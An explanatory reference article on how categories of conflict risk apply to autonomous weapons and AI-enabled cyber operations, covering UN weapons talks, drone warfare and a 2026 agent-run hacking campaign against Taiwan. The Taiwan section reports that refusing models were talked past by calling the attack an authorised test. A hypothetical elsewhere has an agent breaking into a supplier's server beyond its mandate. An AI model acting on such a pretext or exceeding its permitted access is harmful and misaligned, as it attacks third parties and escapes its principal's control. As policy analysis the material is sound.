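# How the Categories of Conflict Risk Apply to Autonomous Weapons and AI-Driven Cyber Operations

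## What do the standard categories of conflict risk sort by?

Conflict risk is the chance that organised violence or hostile action between political actors will begin or worsen, together with the harm it would do. Governments, armed forces, researchers and insurers sort these risks into categories such as conventional, nuclear, asymmetric, interstate, civil, below-threshold, deliberate and accidental. Classifying an event correctly helps an official decide what to do about it, because each category is associated with earlier cases and a customary response.

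Most of these categories took shape before software could pick a target or work its way through a network with little human help. It is therefore not obvious where to place an attack by an autonomous weapon or a break-in that AI software largely runs by itself. But part of the difficulty is older than AI, because the categories rest on five different questions and so don't form a single list from which to choose the right entry.

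### Five questions behind the labels

"Conventional" and "nuclear" classify a conflict by its weapons. In a conventional conflict, the sides fight with weapons that are not nuclear, chemical or biological. Because this definition only specifies what is excluded, it covers rifles, tanks and cruise missiles, as well as any other weapon that nobody had thought of when the term came into use. "Nuclear" refers to only one kind of weapon.

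"Asymmetric" sorts conflicts by relative power. It describes a conflict between sides that differ greatly in power and often in method, since a side that would lose an open battle has good reason to lay ambushes instead. There is no agreed ratio of power at which a conflict becomes asymmetric. Applying the label also requires facts about both sides, whereas an investigator can often identify a weapon from the wreckage alone.

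The categories "interstate", "civil" and "non-state" sort conflicts by who is fighting. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), a Swedish research project that counts the world's armed conflicts, provides commonly used definitions. An interstate conflict is between governments. A civil conflict, which UCDP calls "intrastate", is between a government and a non-governmental party. A non-state conflict is between organised armed groups, none of which is the government of a state. A separate category, one-sided violence, covers governments or organised groups that deliberately kill civilians. UCDP defines a government as the party that controls the capital, rightfully or not, and requires the opposition in a civil conflict to have announced a name for itself. These categories therefore presuppose that someone can identify who is responsible for the violence.

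That scheme does not sort conflicts by weapon or by size. UCDP counts any material means as arms, from sticks and stones to nuclear bombs. The *UCDP/PRIO Armed Conflict Dataset Codebook* (Pettersson, 2026) records a conflict's type and its yearly death toll as separate variables, so a border clash with thirty dead can share a type with a war that kills a hundred thousand.

The "below-threshold" category sorts hostile acts by gravity. A below-threshold operation is too limited to count in law as an armed attack, so it does not entitle a state to use force in self-defence.

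The labels "deliberate" and "accidental" sort escalation by whether anyone intended it. Escalation is an increase in a conflict's intensity or extent that a party regards as significant. These two labels describe a course of events, while the others describe something closer to the situation at a single moment.

### Several labels for one attack

On 11 September 2001, members of al-Qaeda hijacked four airliners, crashed two into the World Trade Center in New York and a third into the Pentagon, and killed nearly 3,000 people. The attack was deliberate. It was conventional by weapon, because the hijackers used nothing nuclear, chemical or biological, and UCDP counts their use of the aircraft as armed force. It was clearly asymmetric in relative power. Its gravity was well over the threshold, and NATO's members invoked their mutual-defence clause the next day.

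Classifying the war by its parties is harder. A network based in Afghanistan had attacked the United States, which sounds like neither an interstate nor a civil conflict. Pettersson lists two further types. In an "extrasystemic" conflict, a state fights to keep control of a territory outside the state system. In practice this is a colonial category, and its last case ended in 1974. An "internationalised intrastate" conflict is between a government and a rebel group, with foreign troops helping at least one of them. By elimination, the war becomes a variety of civil conflict, even though it began with an attack from abroad and was fought mostly in Afghanistan and Pakistan. The killing of office workers in the towers, taken by itself, also fits the definition of one-sided violence.

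All of these labels were accurate, but they suggested different responses. An official who saw an "armed attack" would think of war in Afghanistan, while one who saw an "asymmetric" attack would think of bank records, border checks and informants. Arguing over whether the attack was really conventional or asymmetric would have settled nothing, because the two words describe different aspects of an attack, and the same is true when the attack is carried out by software.

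### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, "can select and engage [attack] targets without further intervention by a human operator". This definition comes from a US Defense Department directive of November 2012, quoted at the time by the Federation of American Scientists. The directive's 2023 revision kept it (Human Rights Watch 2023). In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered another update within 90 days, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. Other governments have not adopted the US wording as a common definition, and as of March 2026 international forums had not agreed on one (Congressional Research Service 2026).

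The nearest thing to one came six months later, from a group of government experts that meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the 1980 treaty that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The group's December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described an autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technical components that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. The description covers a system even if a person has set the parameters of the target, and even if its user means only to damage objects.

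The group revised the wording and adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, as its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, told delegates preparing the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. According to an automatic and unofficial United Nations transcript from the closing hours of the talks, he said that the words "is capable of" govern the whole paragraph, and that neither the purpose for which engineers designed a system nor its primary function matters. He also distinguished between personnel picking out a particular enemy formation themselves and personnel naming a class of targets and letting the system determine which members to engage. A system working in the second way remains an autonomous weapon.

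The text is not legally binding. Nicole van Rooijen of the campaign group Stop Killer Robots complained in Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* that states had weakened it "in the last hours". Anews reported that in November the treaty's review conference gave the experts two more years, with the legal form of any instrument still undecided.

Under a definition based on capability, a munition that can find and attack targets on its own counts as an autonomous weapon even when an officer approves every shot. But an event's risk category may well depend on what the weapon did at the time, which the definition does not cover.

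Sources also disagree about how broad the definition of an autonomous weapon should be. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) relays the complaint that the American definition may include naval mines and heat-seeking missiles. The paper's own example of an early autonomous weapon is the Israeli Harpy of the late 1980s, a munition that loiters in the air and homes in on radar, with simple and predictable tracking. The paper calls for special oversight of weapons that need machine learning to work and that contribute, with some autonomy, to decisions on lethal force. CSIS would extend the definition to the software that fuses sensor feeds and decides what to strike, regardless of which drone or missile delivers the force.

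The narrower definition may well be better for regulators, since retraining can cause a weapon that uses machine learning to misread its surroundings, which can't happen to a mine. The broad definition is more useful for sorting conflicts because it depends on whether a person chose the target, a test that applies to a Harpy as well as to a drone with a neural network on board. A remotely piloted drone is not an autonomous weapon if its operator makes the targeting decisions.

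### AI agents and AI-enabled cyber operations

An AI agent is a model that is given a goal and tools and chooses its own steps towards the goal. The tools might be a web browser, a command line or a set of stolen passwords. The agent's principal is the person, company or state that deploys it and sets its task.

Older definitions of an autonomous agent disagree about whose goals the agent pursues. An Australian Army Research Centre paper, *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force*, quotes Stan Franklin and Art Graesser, for whom an agent acts "in pursuit of its own agenda", but sides with the legal scholar Tim McFarland, for whom it pursues goals that its operator gave it earlier. On McFarland's view, autonomy is a form of control that the operator exercises beforehand instead of continuously. This is the better starting point for conflict because it recognizes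 that the system acts for a principal, but it can be taken too far. The paper holds that autonomous systems, once activated, can behave only according to the instructions in their code, though it grants that machine learning leaves the individual steps open. Those open steps make up most of what an AI agent does, because developers train a model instead of writing out its conduct line by line. A principal who sets the goal may learn only afterwards how the agent pursued it.

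An AI-enabled cyber operation is an intrusion, disruption or theft in computer systems in which AI does a substantial part of the work. "Substantial" is a matter of judgement. An operation qualifies if an AI agent searches for weak points, writes the attack code and sorts the stolen files, but not if a chatbot only polishes one email in a year-long campaign.

Cyber operations, like weapons, can be autonomous without using AI, and Stuxnet is the standard example. This malicious program, reportedly created by the United States and Israel, was discovered in 2010 after it had entered Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It altered the speed of the centrifuges while showing their operators normal readings, and damaged about 1,000 of them. Because the plant's computers had no outside connection, the program's makers had to build in every function beforehand, so that it could spread, recognise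 the right machines and damage them fully autonomously, which it did without AI.

Officials have mostly treated the two technologies separately. The US directive on autonomous weapons expressly excludes cyberspace systems, and *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force* describes UN diplomats discussing autonomy in one set of meetings and cyber operations in another. This separation has some physical basis, since an autonomous weapon is usually a machine in one place, while a software agent can copy itself across many systems.

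### Four degrees of delegation

How much a person delegates to AI varies between operations, and even within one. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a loitering munition that switches between human-authorised and AI-executed attacks, depending on the mission. They find labels such as "human-in-the-loop" too vague to capture this. Four degrees of delegation are enough here, provided they are applied to acts rather than machines.

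At the lowest level, a person uses the system as a tool. For example, an intruder might ask a model to explain a piece of code, read the answer and decide what to type next.

Under supervision, the system does more of the work while a person watches and can approve, correct or stop it. An officer who has only a few seconds for each target is still part of the decision process but may contribute little to it.

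An agent can also be left to pursue a goal, with the principal setting the task but taking no part in the steps. Stuxnet came close to this inside Natanz, although its makers had written the steps as well as the goal. A closer precursor is Mayhem, the program that won a 2016 contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Once started, it selected without human intervention which of its own flaws to patch, which rival teams to attack and which of their weaknesses to exploit.

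Finally, an agent may act out of scope, meaning that it does something its principal neither ordered nor authorised. Suppose a company tells an agent to test the company's own defences, and the agent breaks into a supplier's server because a useful password is stored there. The agent is still pursuing its assigned task, but by a route outside its permission, so this differs from a mechanical malfunction such as a missile's broken fin. The break-in also requires no more autonomy than the authorised test did. Whether an action is out of scope depends on the mandate, so nobody can recognise such an action without knowing what the mandate was.

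Outsiders often lack that knowledge. Anews notes that even for weapons already in use, public information does not always show how much humans were involved in a particular attack.

### A test for each category

This reference uses three questions of its own to judge how well a category works when software carries out an attack. What fact places an event in the category? Can anyone still establish that fact? Does the category, once applied, still guide a response? No court, ministry or database uses this test in this form.

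The questions are separate because a category can fail one and pass the others. Uppsala keeps a list of "unclear cases", which UCDP's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes as conflicts that probably meet all three criteria of its definition but lack information on one of them, such as the number of deaths. The problem in these cases is missing evidence, not the category itself. In the war with al-Qaeda, by contrast, the parties were well known, but the category "internationalised intrastate conflict" gave officials very little guidance on what to do.

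The table shows which fact each category depends on and how governments usually respond, though they depart from these habits fairly often.

| Category | Sorts by | Fact it depends on | Response it usually suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | Weapon | The weapons are not nuclear, chemical or biological | Military defence, arms control, the general laws of war |
| Nuclear | Weapon | A party uses a nuclear weapon, or may do so | Deterrence by threat of retaliation, contact between leaders, limits on arsenals |
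| Asymmetric | Relative power | The sides differ greatly in power | Protection of exposed targets, intelligence work, pressure on the weaker side's funds and backers |
| Interstate | Parties | Governments oppose each other | Diplomacy, sanctions, help from allies |
| Civil | Parties | A government fights a non-governmental group | Ceasefire talks, mediation, peacekeepers |
| Non-state | Parties | Organised groups fight each other and none is a government | Policing, local mediation |
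| Below-threshold | Gravity | The harm falls short of an armed attack | Public blame, expulsions, sanctions, other measures without armed force |
| Deliberate | How the conflict grows | A party meant to escalate | Deterrence or a bargain |
| Accidental | How the conflict grows | No party meant to escalate | Hotlines, explanations, a pause while someone finds the fault |

The facts in the third column require very different evidence. Wreckage can identify a weapon, and damage surveys reveal much about gravity. Assessing relative power requires an estimate of both sides' strength. Intention is the hardest to establish, because the evidence for it is in orders, messages and the memories of the people involved. Uppsala's researchers avoid motive altogether. They record what the parties claim to be fighting over, and Pettersson states explicitly that this reveals nothing about why they fight.

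## Are autonomous weapons a conventional risk?

Autonomous weapons are a conventional risk if the category is defined by the type of weapon. A drone that picks its own target usually kills with the same explosive as one that a pilot steers, and a piece of the warhead is enough to show that the weapon was conventional. It is less clear whether the category is still useful for choosing a response, because the usual responses to conventional threats rely on facts that autonomy can change, such as who chose the target and how many people the attack required.

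### A function in a treaty about weapons

According to Human Rights Watch (2026), the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons covers weapons that states consider excessively injurious or indiscriminate. Its prohibitions are in separate protocols, most of which deal with one type of weapon. Autonomy doesn't fit well into this structure because engineers can add it to a missile, a boat or a gun turret, sometimes by updating the software without changing the hardware.

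According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, states held expert meetings on the subject under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons from 2014 and set up the present expert group in 2016. The convention's format suited them because they can add a protocol without reopening the rest of the treaty. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) points to the protocol on blinding lasers, which prohibited those weapons before their use became widespread. That precedent is weaker than it sounds, because a blinding laser does only one thing and armies could give it up without losing much else. A ban on autonomy would affect drones, missiles and air defences on which they already rely.

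Membership probably matters more than format. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, according to an automatic United Nations transcript, India valued the Convention for bringing the major military powers together with a wider membership. Russia called it the best possible platform and said that discussions elsewhere would be counterproductive. South Africa, unlike Russia, wanted a mandate to negotiate, but it also warned against moving the talks. The Convention decides by consensus, so Russia can block any rule it dislikes. Supporters of a treaty get a chance to bind the countries that build the weapons.

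The choice of forum is therefore weak evidence of what kind of risk autonomous weapons pose. No expert body examined autonomy and found it conventional. Diplomats even handle software in nuclear command separately. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) records a resolution demanding human control in nuclear command, which passed by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions.

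Autonomy also limits arms control. Inspectors can't count autonomous drones the way they count tanks if the same model flies with or without the relevant software. This may be why the draft rules focus on how the weapons are used. Under the December 2025 text of the GGE on LAWS, the Convention's expert group, states would limit the types of targets, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks that a system may carry out by itself. They would also prevent a system from significantly changing its own mission parameters, for example by learning in flight.

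### The votes of October and November 2026

In October 2026 the First Committee, the General Assembly's disarmament committee, voted on a resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons. The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’* reported that 163 states voted in favour and five against: the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea. Nine abstained, among them China, Iran and Saudi Arabia.

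The same committee had passed earlier resolutions on the subject by similar majorities. CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons* reports 164 votes in favour in 2023, and Stop Killer Robots (2025) reports 156 in 2025. But the 2026 resolution demanded more. In 2025 the committee asked the experts to finish their set of elements "with a view to future negotiation", and in 2026 it called for the negotiations themselves. The United States was not among the five countries that opposed the 2023 resolution, but it had since joined the opponents.

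The 163 votes in favour had political weight but could not start anything. The Convention has 128 parties, so at least 35 of the states that voted in favour don't belong to it. Any one party can also block action by the others.

Russia used that position on the first day of the Review Conference, 16 November, to block the agenda by objecting to the presence of observers such as the European Union and civil society groups. Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Khaama Press reported that around 100 countries supported introducing binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed that approach. The United States had proposed a five-year process towards a non-binding text.

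The intermediate positions are harder to describe. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian account of The Guardian's reporting, lists European and NATO states, Ukraine, China and Iran as supporting or open to a new protocol, and Britain, France, Germany, Türkiye, Japan and South Korea as opposing new binding law. The two lists overlap, perhaps because a state can be willing to negotiate without being willing to be bound. In September, France told the preparatory meeting that it could accept a mandate to negotiate "a future instrument", which leaves the legal form open. China's abstention in October is compatible with its reported openness in November for the same reason.

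The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise. The expert group has two years to develop an instrument by consensus and recommend its legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol, Anews reported. Some delegations refused the word "negotiate", the conference's president said in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, so the delegates settled on "develop". The existing laws of war apply to autonomous weapons, but no treaty deals with them specifically.

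Negotiators also cut provisions from the text that the experts inherit. According to *Росія не зняла заперечень*, a report by the Ukrainian news agency РБК-Україна, American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending the draft in Geneva and removed a requirement that a person check AI-identified military targets before a strike. In August, before the final session, the ICRC had complained that the draft contained no ban on systems that target people. The draft had also lost a rule limiting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships.

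### One drone on three flights

Suppose a pilot attacks an army truck with a small explosive drone, watching through its camera and steering until impact. The pilot has chosen this truck and can turn the drone away if a school bus pulls up beside the target. The drone needs a radio link for the whole flight, so a jammer near the truck may save the truck.

On the second flight, the pilot marks the truck on the screen from several hundred metres away, and software keeps the truck in view and flies the rest of the way. A person has still chosen the target, so this is not yet a search under the distinction the experts' chair made in the United Nations transcript. The second flight is mainly more likely to hit, because jamming no longer works on the last stretch. If the link fails, the pilot also can't call off the attack.

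On the third flight, a commander gives the drone a description of military trucks and half an hour to search an area of a few square kilometres. The drone finds a truck and attacks it. The commander may not know beforehand which truck it will hit, or exactly when and where.

This last flight differs from the others in ways that matter for conflict risk. One crew can launch many drones because none needs a pilot's attention. There may be no control signal for the other side to trace. The commander intends to attack a class of objects rather than a particular one, so the drone could destroy something nobody meant to attack. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time and then returns to civilian use. A pilot watching the bus might notice that the soldiers had got off, but a drone that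 matches shapes to a description would attack it either way.

The third drone might hit an aid convoy from a neighbouring country. The government that launched it could say, perhaps truthfully, that it never meant to, but the proof would be in the mission settings and in what the commander knew about the drone's error rate. The neighbour would have only the wreckage, which would look the same after any of the three flights. In all three cases the attack is conventional, and the parties and their relative power are the same. Autonomy mostly affects the distinction between deliberate and accidental attacks, which depends on evidence the victim doesn't have.

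Under the experts' definition, a drone with a search mode counts as an autonomous weapon on all three flights. That won't help the neighbour much, because after an attack officials need to know which mode was on.

### Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East

Battlefield reports often don't distinguish between these three flights. The best-documented autonomy in Ukraine is of the second kind. Both armies have used drones that lock on to a target a pilot has chosen and finish the approach without a radio link, which lets them get through the heavy jamming at the front. Groups of drones have also begun to divide tasks among themselves. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that a Ukrainian unit had used software from the company Swarmer in more than 100 operations, typically with three drones. After a person authorised the attack, the drones coordinated the timing of their strikes. РБК-Україна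 likewise reports that operators increasingly assign a task to a group instead of piloting each drone, and that manufacturers expect a person to keep making the decision to strike.

There is less evidence for the third kind of flight. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service said that a Russian attack drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets by itself, and published details of the computer inside it. A captured computer is decent evidence of what the drone could do, but it doesn't establish that the Russians had switched on the search function during a particular attack, or that it worked. The claim also comes from a party to the war. Campaigners have made broader allegations about Russian use.

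Perhaps the most useful estimate comes from activists, who told reporters in November that drones able to strike targets independently had been deployed in some instances but not widely, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*. The activists urgently want a treaty and have every reason to stress how far the weapons have spread, so their modest estimate deserves some trust.

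Drones have become important in Sudan, but the evidence cited here is too weak to count it as a confirmed case of autonomous weapons use. Drones repeatedly struck Port Sudan, then the government's wartime seat, in May 2025, but a drone can fly hundreds of kilometres to fixed coordinates without selecting a target. Khaama Press relays a Reuters statement that weapons with autonomous capabilities have raised concerns in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. "Autonomous capabilities" could mean either an autopilot or the ability to choose whom to kill.

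Accounts of war in the Middle East tend to confuse autonomous weapons with software that helps people list targets. Antena 3 reports that Israel and the United States used AI targeting systems in tens of thousands of strikes in Gaza and Iran, and that the Pentagon hit more than 1,000 targets on the first day of its war with Iran. If an officer approves a building that the software listed and a pilot bombs it, no autonomous weapon is involved. The pace is still a reason to ask how carefully officers reviewed the targets. A thousand targets in a day averages one every minute and a half, but many teams can work in parallel, so the figure doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target.

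The autonomous weapons that people accept most readily are older and defensive. For decades, warships have carried guns that track and fire at incoming missiles on their own once the crew switches them to automatic. These guns meet a capability-based definition of an autonomous weapon, but they shoot at missiles close to the ship and seldom cause diplomatic trouble. The confirmed cases range from a ship's last defence against missiles to a drone finishing an approach that a pilot began. Most of the worry is about a third use, for which there is little public proof.

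### Does an empty aircraft make war cheaper?

Opponents of autonomous weapons often argue that the weapons will make wars more likely. According to Stop Killer Robots, the First Committee's 2025 resolution listed "lowering the threshold for" conflict among the risks. The argument is that leaders hesitate to start wars partly because their own soldiers will die and voters will blame them, and that this reason weakens if machines do the fighting.

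This argument is about uncrewed weapons, only some of which are autonomous. A remotely piloted drone already keeps its pilot out of danger, so a leader who uses one already has fewer military deaths to answer for. Autonomy adds something when it lets a state attack with fewer operators or through heavy jamming.

Uncrewed aircraft may also limit escalation when one is shot down. In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, had national security professionals respond to a simulated crisis in which an adversary shot down one of their aircraft. He varied whether the aircraft was a drone or had a crew, and participants responded with more restraint when it was a drone. Lin-Greenberg calls this "remote-controlled restraint", in which leaders face less emotional and political pressure to retaliate because there are no deaths to avenge. He also checked the result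 with a survey experiment and historical cases, which makes it less likely to reflect the peculiarities of one group of players.

A well-known real case closely resembles his games. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump approved retaliatory strikes and then called them off, and he told reporters that it would have made a big difference if someone had been aboard. But killing a crew doesn't always lead to retaliation. In April 1969 North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane, killing all 31 people on board. President Nixon considered air strikes but instead resumed the flights with fighter escorts.

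I would not treat the wargames as evidence that drones make crises safe, for two reasons. -

In the games, the side that showed restraint had lost only a machine. A country that has just lost citizens to an autonomous drone may be less restrained. The games also examined responses to a loss, not the decision to send the aircraft. Drones could make each incident less likely to escalate and still lead to more conflict if governments used them for more risky missions. As a hypothetical example, if governments ran three times as many such missions and each was half as likely to end in a serious clash, the expected number of serious clashes would rise by half.

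The argument that autonomous weapons make force politically easier to use, because they put fewer soldiers at risk, seems strongest for raids, patrols and isolated strikes, which a government can stop after a day. It is much weaker for full-scale war. Russia and Ukraine use enormous numbers of drones and have still suffered hundreds of thousands of casualties, because holding territory takes people, who are exposed to enemy fire. A leader could expect to lose only machines if the enemy couldn't reach the leader's own soldiers or cities.

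The usual conventional response needs some adjustment, because a threat to shoot down the next intruder deters the owner of a cheap drone less than it deters a pilot. The defender may have to threaten the launch site or the factory instead, which would put people at risk again.

### Should large swarms count as weapons of mass destruction?

Some researchers think "conventional" is the wrong category for large swarms of autonomous weapons that target people. The United Nations' 1948 working definition of weapons of mass destruction covers atomic, radiological, and lethal chemical and biological weapons, as well as any future weapon with comparable destructive effect, which could include such swarms.

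Zachary Kallenborn, an American analyst of drone warfare, argued in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (2020) that some armed and fully autonomous swarms would count as weapons of mass destruction, given the harm they could do and the difficulty of keeping them from killing civilians. The computer scientist Stuart Russell stresses that a few people could launch ten thousand autonomous drones, while ten thousand rifles need ten thousand soldiers to fire them. The number of deaths would then depend on how many drones an attacker could buy. Unlike a nuclear weapon, such a swarm could also leave buildings standing and pick out people who matched a description.

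Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes on military technology, rejected this picture in *Why You Shouldn't Fear "Slaughterbots"* (2017), a reply to a short film in which tiny drones massacre students and politicians. He expected defenders to develop countermeasures and doubted that terrorists could obtain lethal drones in such quantities. Russell and three colleagues answered in 2018 that manufacturers could mass-produce these weapons, and expressed little confidence in the defences.

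The war in Ukraine has since settled part of this dispute by showing that production is no longer a serious obstacle. Ukraine alone makes millions of drones each year. But the war has also led to defenses such as nets over roads, jammers on vehicles and drones that ram other drones. To kill 10,000 people with drones that each kill one person and succeed half the time, an attacker would have to bring 20,000 of them within range of the victims before anyone noticed. That is much harder than buying the drones, though a state could perhaps do it to an unprepared city.

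A better objection to calling drone swarms weapons of mass destruction is that the classification would depend on the number of drones and their targets, which an inspector couldn't determine from the hardware. The hundred drones that attack a column of tanks may be the same machines as the first hundred used in a massacre, whereas a nuclear weapon is a weapon of mass destruction whatever its target. The label is also already applied broadly. American prosecutors charged the surviving Boston Marathon bomber with using a weapon of mass destruction for a bomb made from a pressure cooker.

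Calling drone swarms weapons of mass destruction would stigmatize them and strengthen the case for a ban. But it might also suggest that a nuclear threat is a fitting response to a drone attack, which would make a conventional war more dangerous.

The ICRC's proposal would ban autonomous weapons triggered by "the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", without classifying them as weapons of mass destruction. The ban would apply to any number of drones, so nobody would have to decide when a group becomes a swarm. The ICRC's reasons have little to do with mass killing. It finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not seriously risk attacking civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. It also fears that police forces, armed groups and criminals would acquire the weapons.

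The wording closely follows the definition of anti-personnel mines in the 1997 treaty that bans them. States agreed to that ban while still treating mines as conventional weapons, and they did so outside the Convention, without the United States, Russia or China. The treaty greatly reduced the use of mines for a generation. In 2025, with Russia's invasion of Ukraine in mind, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states announced that they were leaving it.

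## Does "asymmetric" still identify the weaker side?

It is hard to tell from the scene of an attack which side is stronger, so officials often guess from the method. A roadside bomb suggests insurgents, while a patient, intricate hack of a ministry suggests a powerful state. Both guesses were fairly reliable for a long time. Cheap drones have made the first less reliable, mostly without AI, and AI agents are now making the second less reliable too.

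### Power, method and stakes

"Asymmetric" can refer to a difference in power, method or stakes, and the three often occur together. One side may have far more soldiers, money and industry than the other. One may lay ambushes while the other seeks open battle. One may be fighting for its survival while the other could survive a defeat. All three differences were present in Vietnam, where the United States was stronger, fought more conventionally and had less to lose.

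The political scientist Andrew Mack argued in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* (1975) that the outcome depends mostly on what each side has at stake. The Vietnamese communists could not invade the United States, so the war never threatened America's survival and no president could ask the public for unlimited sacrifice. The communists had everything at stake, and they only had to avoid defeat and keep inflicting losses until the war lost political support in the United States.

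Ivan Arreguín-Toft replied in *How the Weak Win Wars* (2001) that this explains too little, because weak sides with everything at stake often lose, and strong sides often convince themselves that a small war is vital. He examined about 200 conflicts between 1800 and 1998 in which one side had at least a five-to-one advantage on a combined measure of population and armed forces. The strong side won about 71% of them, but the weak side's share of victories rose from about 12% in the first half of the nineteenth century to 55% after 1950.

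He attributed the outcomes to the methods each side used. A direct approach targets the enemy's armed forces, while an indirect one targets the enemy's will to fight, as guerrillas do. The strong side won 76% of the wars in which both sides used the same approach, but the weak side won 63% of those in which the approaches differed. These figures depend on giving each war a single label, which is imprecise for wars that changed character halfway through.

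Neither theory supports inferring a side's power from its methods. Strong states can choose indirect methods too, and Arreguín-Toft's indirect category includes their attacks on civilians. A strong state that loses drones instead of soldiers may also be harder to wear down in the way Mack described.

### Cheap drones on both sides

The usual argument that drones favour the weaker side is that they cost far less than the missiles used to shoot them down. Published estimates for a Shahed, an Iranian-designed long-range drone that explodes when it hits its target, mostly fall between $20,000 and $50,000. A Patriot interceptor missile costs about $4 million. If the drone costs $35,000, the defender spends more than a hundred times as much as the attacker, and twice that if the crew fires two missiles to be safe.

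Ukraine has changed this calculation with small interceptor drones that cost a few thousand dollars each. If each interceptor costs $3,000 and half miss, the defender spends an average of $6,000 to bring down a $35,000 drone, which is a good trade even after including some of the cost of radar and crews.

The price of an attacking drone is also a poor guide to how much a defender should spend to stop it. A $4 million missile may be worth the price if it saves a power station. The more serious problem is the supply of missiles, because factories make hundreds of Patriot interceptors a year but tens of thousands of attack drones.

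The side that uses cheap drones is often the stronger one. Russia has launched tens of thousands of Shahed-type drones at Ukraine, which has about a quarter of Russia's population. The United States has built its own version, called LUCAS, for roughly $35,000 each. An investigator who finds the remains of a cheap drone therefore learns very little about its owner's power.

Hardly any of this depends on AI. A basic Shahed flies to coordinates entered before launch, and a pilot usually steers the interceptor for most of its flight. Software that takes over in the last seconds can raise the interceptor's hit rate and make the pilot's job easier, so AI's small contribution here probably helps the defender.

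Mexico's cartels are a better example of drone use by groups weaker than a state. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) cites CSIS figures of 5 cartel drone attacks in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023. The 2023 pace was more than double that of 2022. Better recording may explain some of the increase, but it seems unlikely to account for a fiftyfold rise.

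This isn't evidence about AI either. Kempkey and colleagues write that "what has transferred so far is human skill, not AI knowledge". They mention reports that people linked to cartels joined Ukraine's International Legion to learn to fly drones, but note that the attacks had multiplied before those reports appeared.

"Asymmetric" is also hard to apply in Mexico, where cartels have used drones against soldiers, rival cartels and villagers. A cartel is weaker than the soldiers, roughly equal to its rivals and far stronger than the villagers.

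### Taiwan, July 2026

In cyber operations, by contrast, investigators tended to attribute broad, well-organised intrusions to states, because few others could pay the staff. A campaign in Taiwan shows why this inference is becoming less reliable.

On 12 August 2026 the Israeli security company Dream published a post about the hacking of an unnamed Asian government. The Financial Times identified the target as Taiwan. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1646* (2026) dates the campaign to 1–4 July. CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan* reports that Dream found the attackers' working files in an online archive of nearly 1,400 documents.

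SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026) gives the fullest account of Dream's findings. The attackers had built their system on two free agent programs, Hermes and OpenClaw. Up to eight agents worked in parallel, each on its own target or technique, through 12 waves. The system ranked attack routes by how many of their steps the agents had already confirmed and how likely each was to reach a dead end. Between waves, agents searched public security research for methods that suited the target. They also discarded seven of their own findings as false alarms. Some of the models refused to take part until the operators described the work as an authorised test.

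Dream counted 85 compromised accounts and more than 2,500 stolen personnel records. The agents then scanned a nuclear safety agency, government suppliers and at least seven energy companies for weaknesses, which does not mean they broke into them.

The individual techniques were ordinary. Diana Kelley of Noma Security told SecureWorld that the agents used known problems such as weak passwords and exposed interfaces. But attacking so many systems at once for four days would once have suggested that a state was responsible. It used to require a team, but much of the work can now be done with software by someone who knows how to set it up.

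How much that person did is disputed. SecureWorld put "fully autonomous" in its headline, while Dream itself wrote "near-autonomous". Blanchard and Satter (2026) reported in *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* that Taiwan's digital ministry described a mixture of manual hacking and AI agents. Cris Thomas, a researcher at the security company Semgrep, told them that "there was a capable operator in charge". According to CyberScoop, Dream also stressed that a system like this "takes more work than 'just' running a model". So assembling the free parts still took skill.

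The attacker's identity is still unknown. Dream did not name a group, but it noted that the internal status reports were in Simplified Chinese, the script of mainland China, and that material about the target was in Traditional Chinese, the script of Taiwan. The ministry said the attack came from overseas but did not name a country, according to Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026). Language is decent evidence of where an operator comes from but weak evidence of whom they work for, and a careful operator could fake it.

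Dream's figures also warrant some caution. The company declined to share its data with Blanchard and Satter, and the ministry's statement supports the outline of the story but does not confirm the totals.

The published evidence fits two opposite cases of asymmetry. Beijing may have been behind the campaign, in which case a great power used free software against a much smaller neighbour. Or a few freelancers may have run a campaign against a government that until recently would have required a well-funded team.

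### ARTEX and its many users

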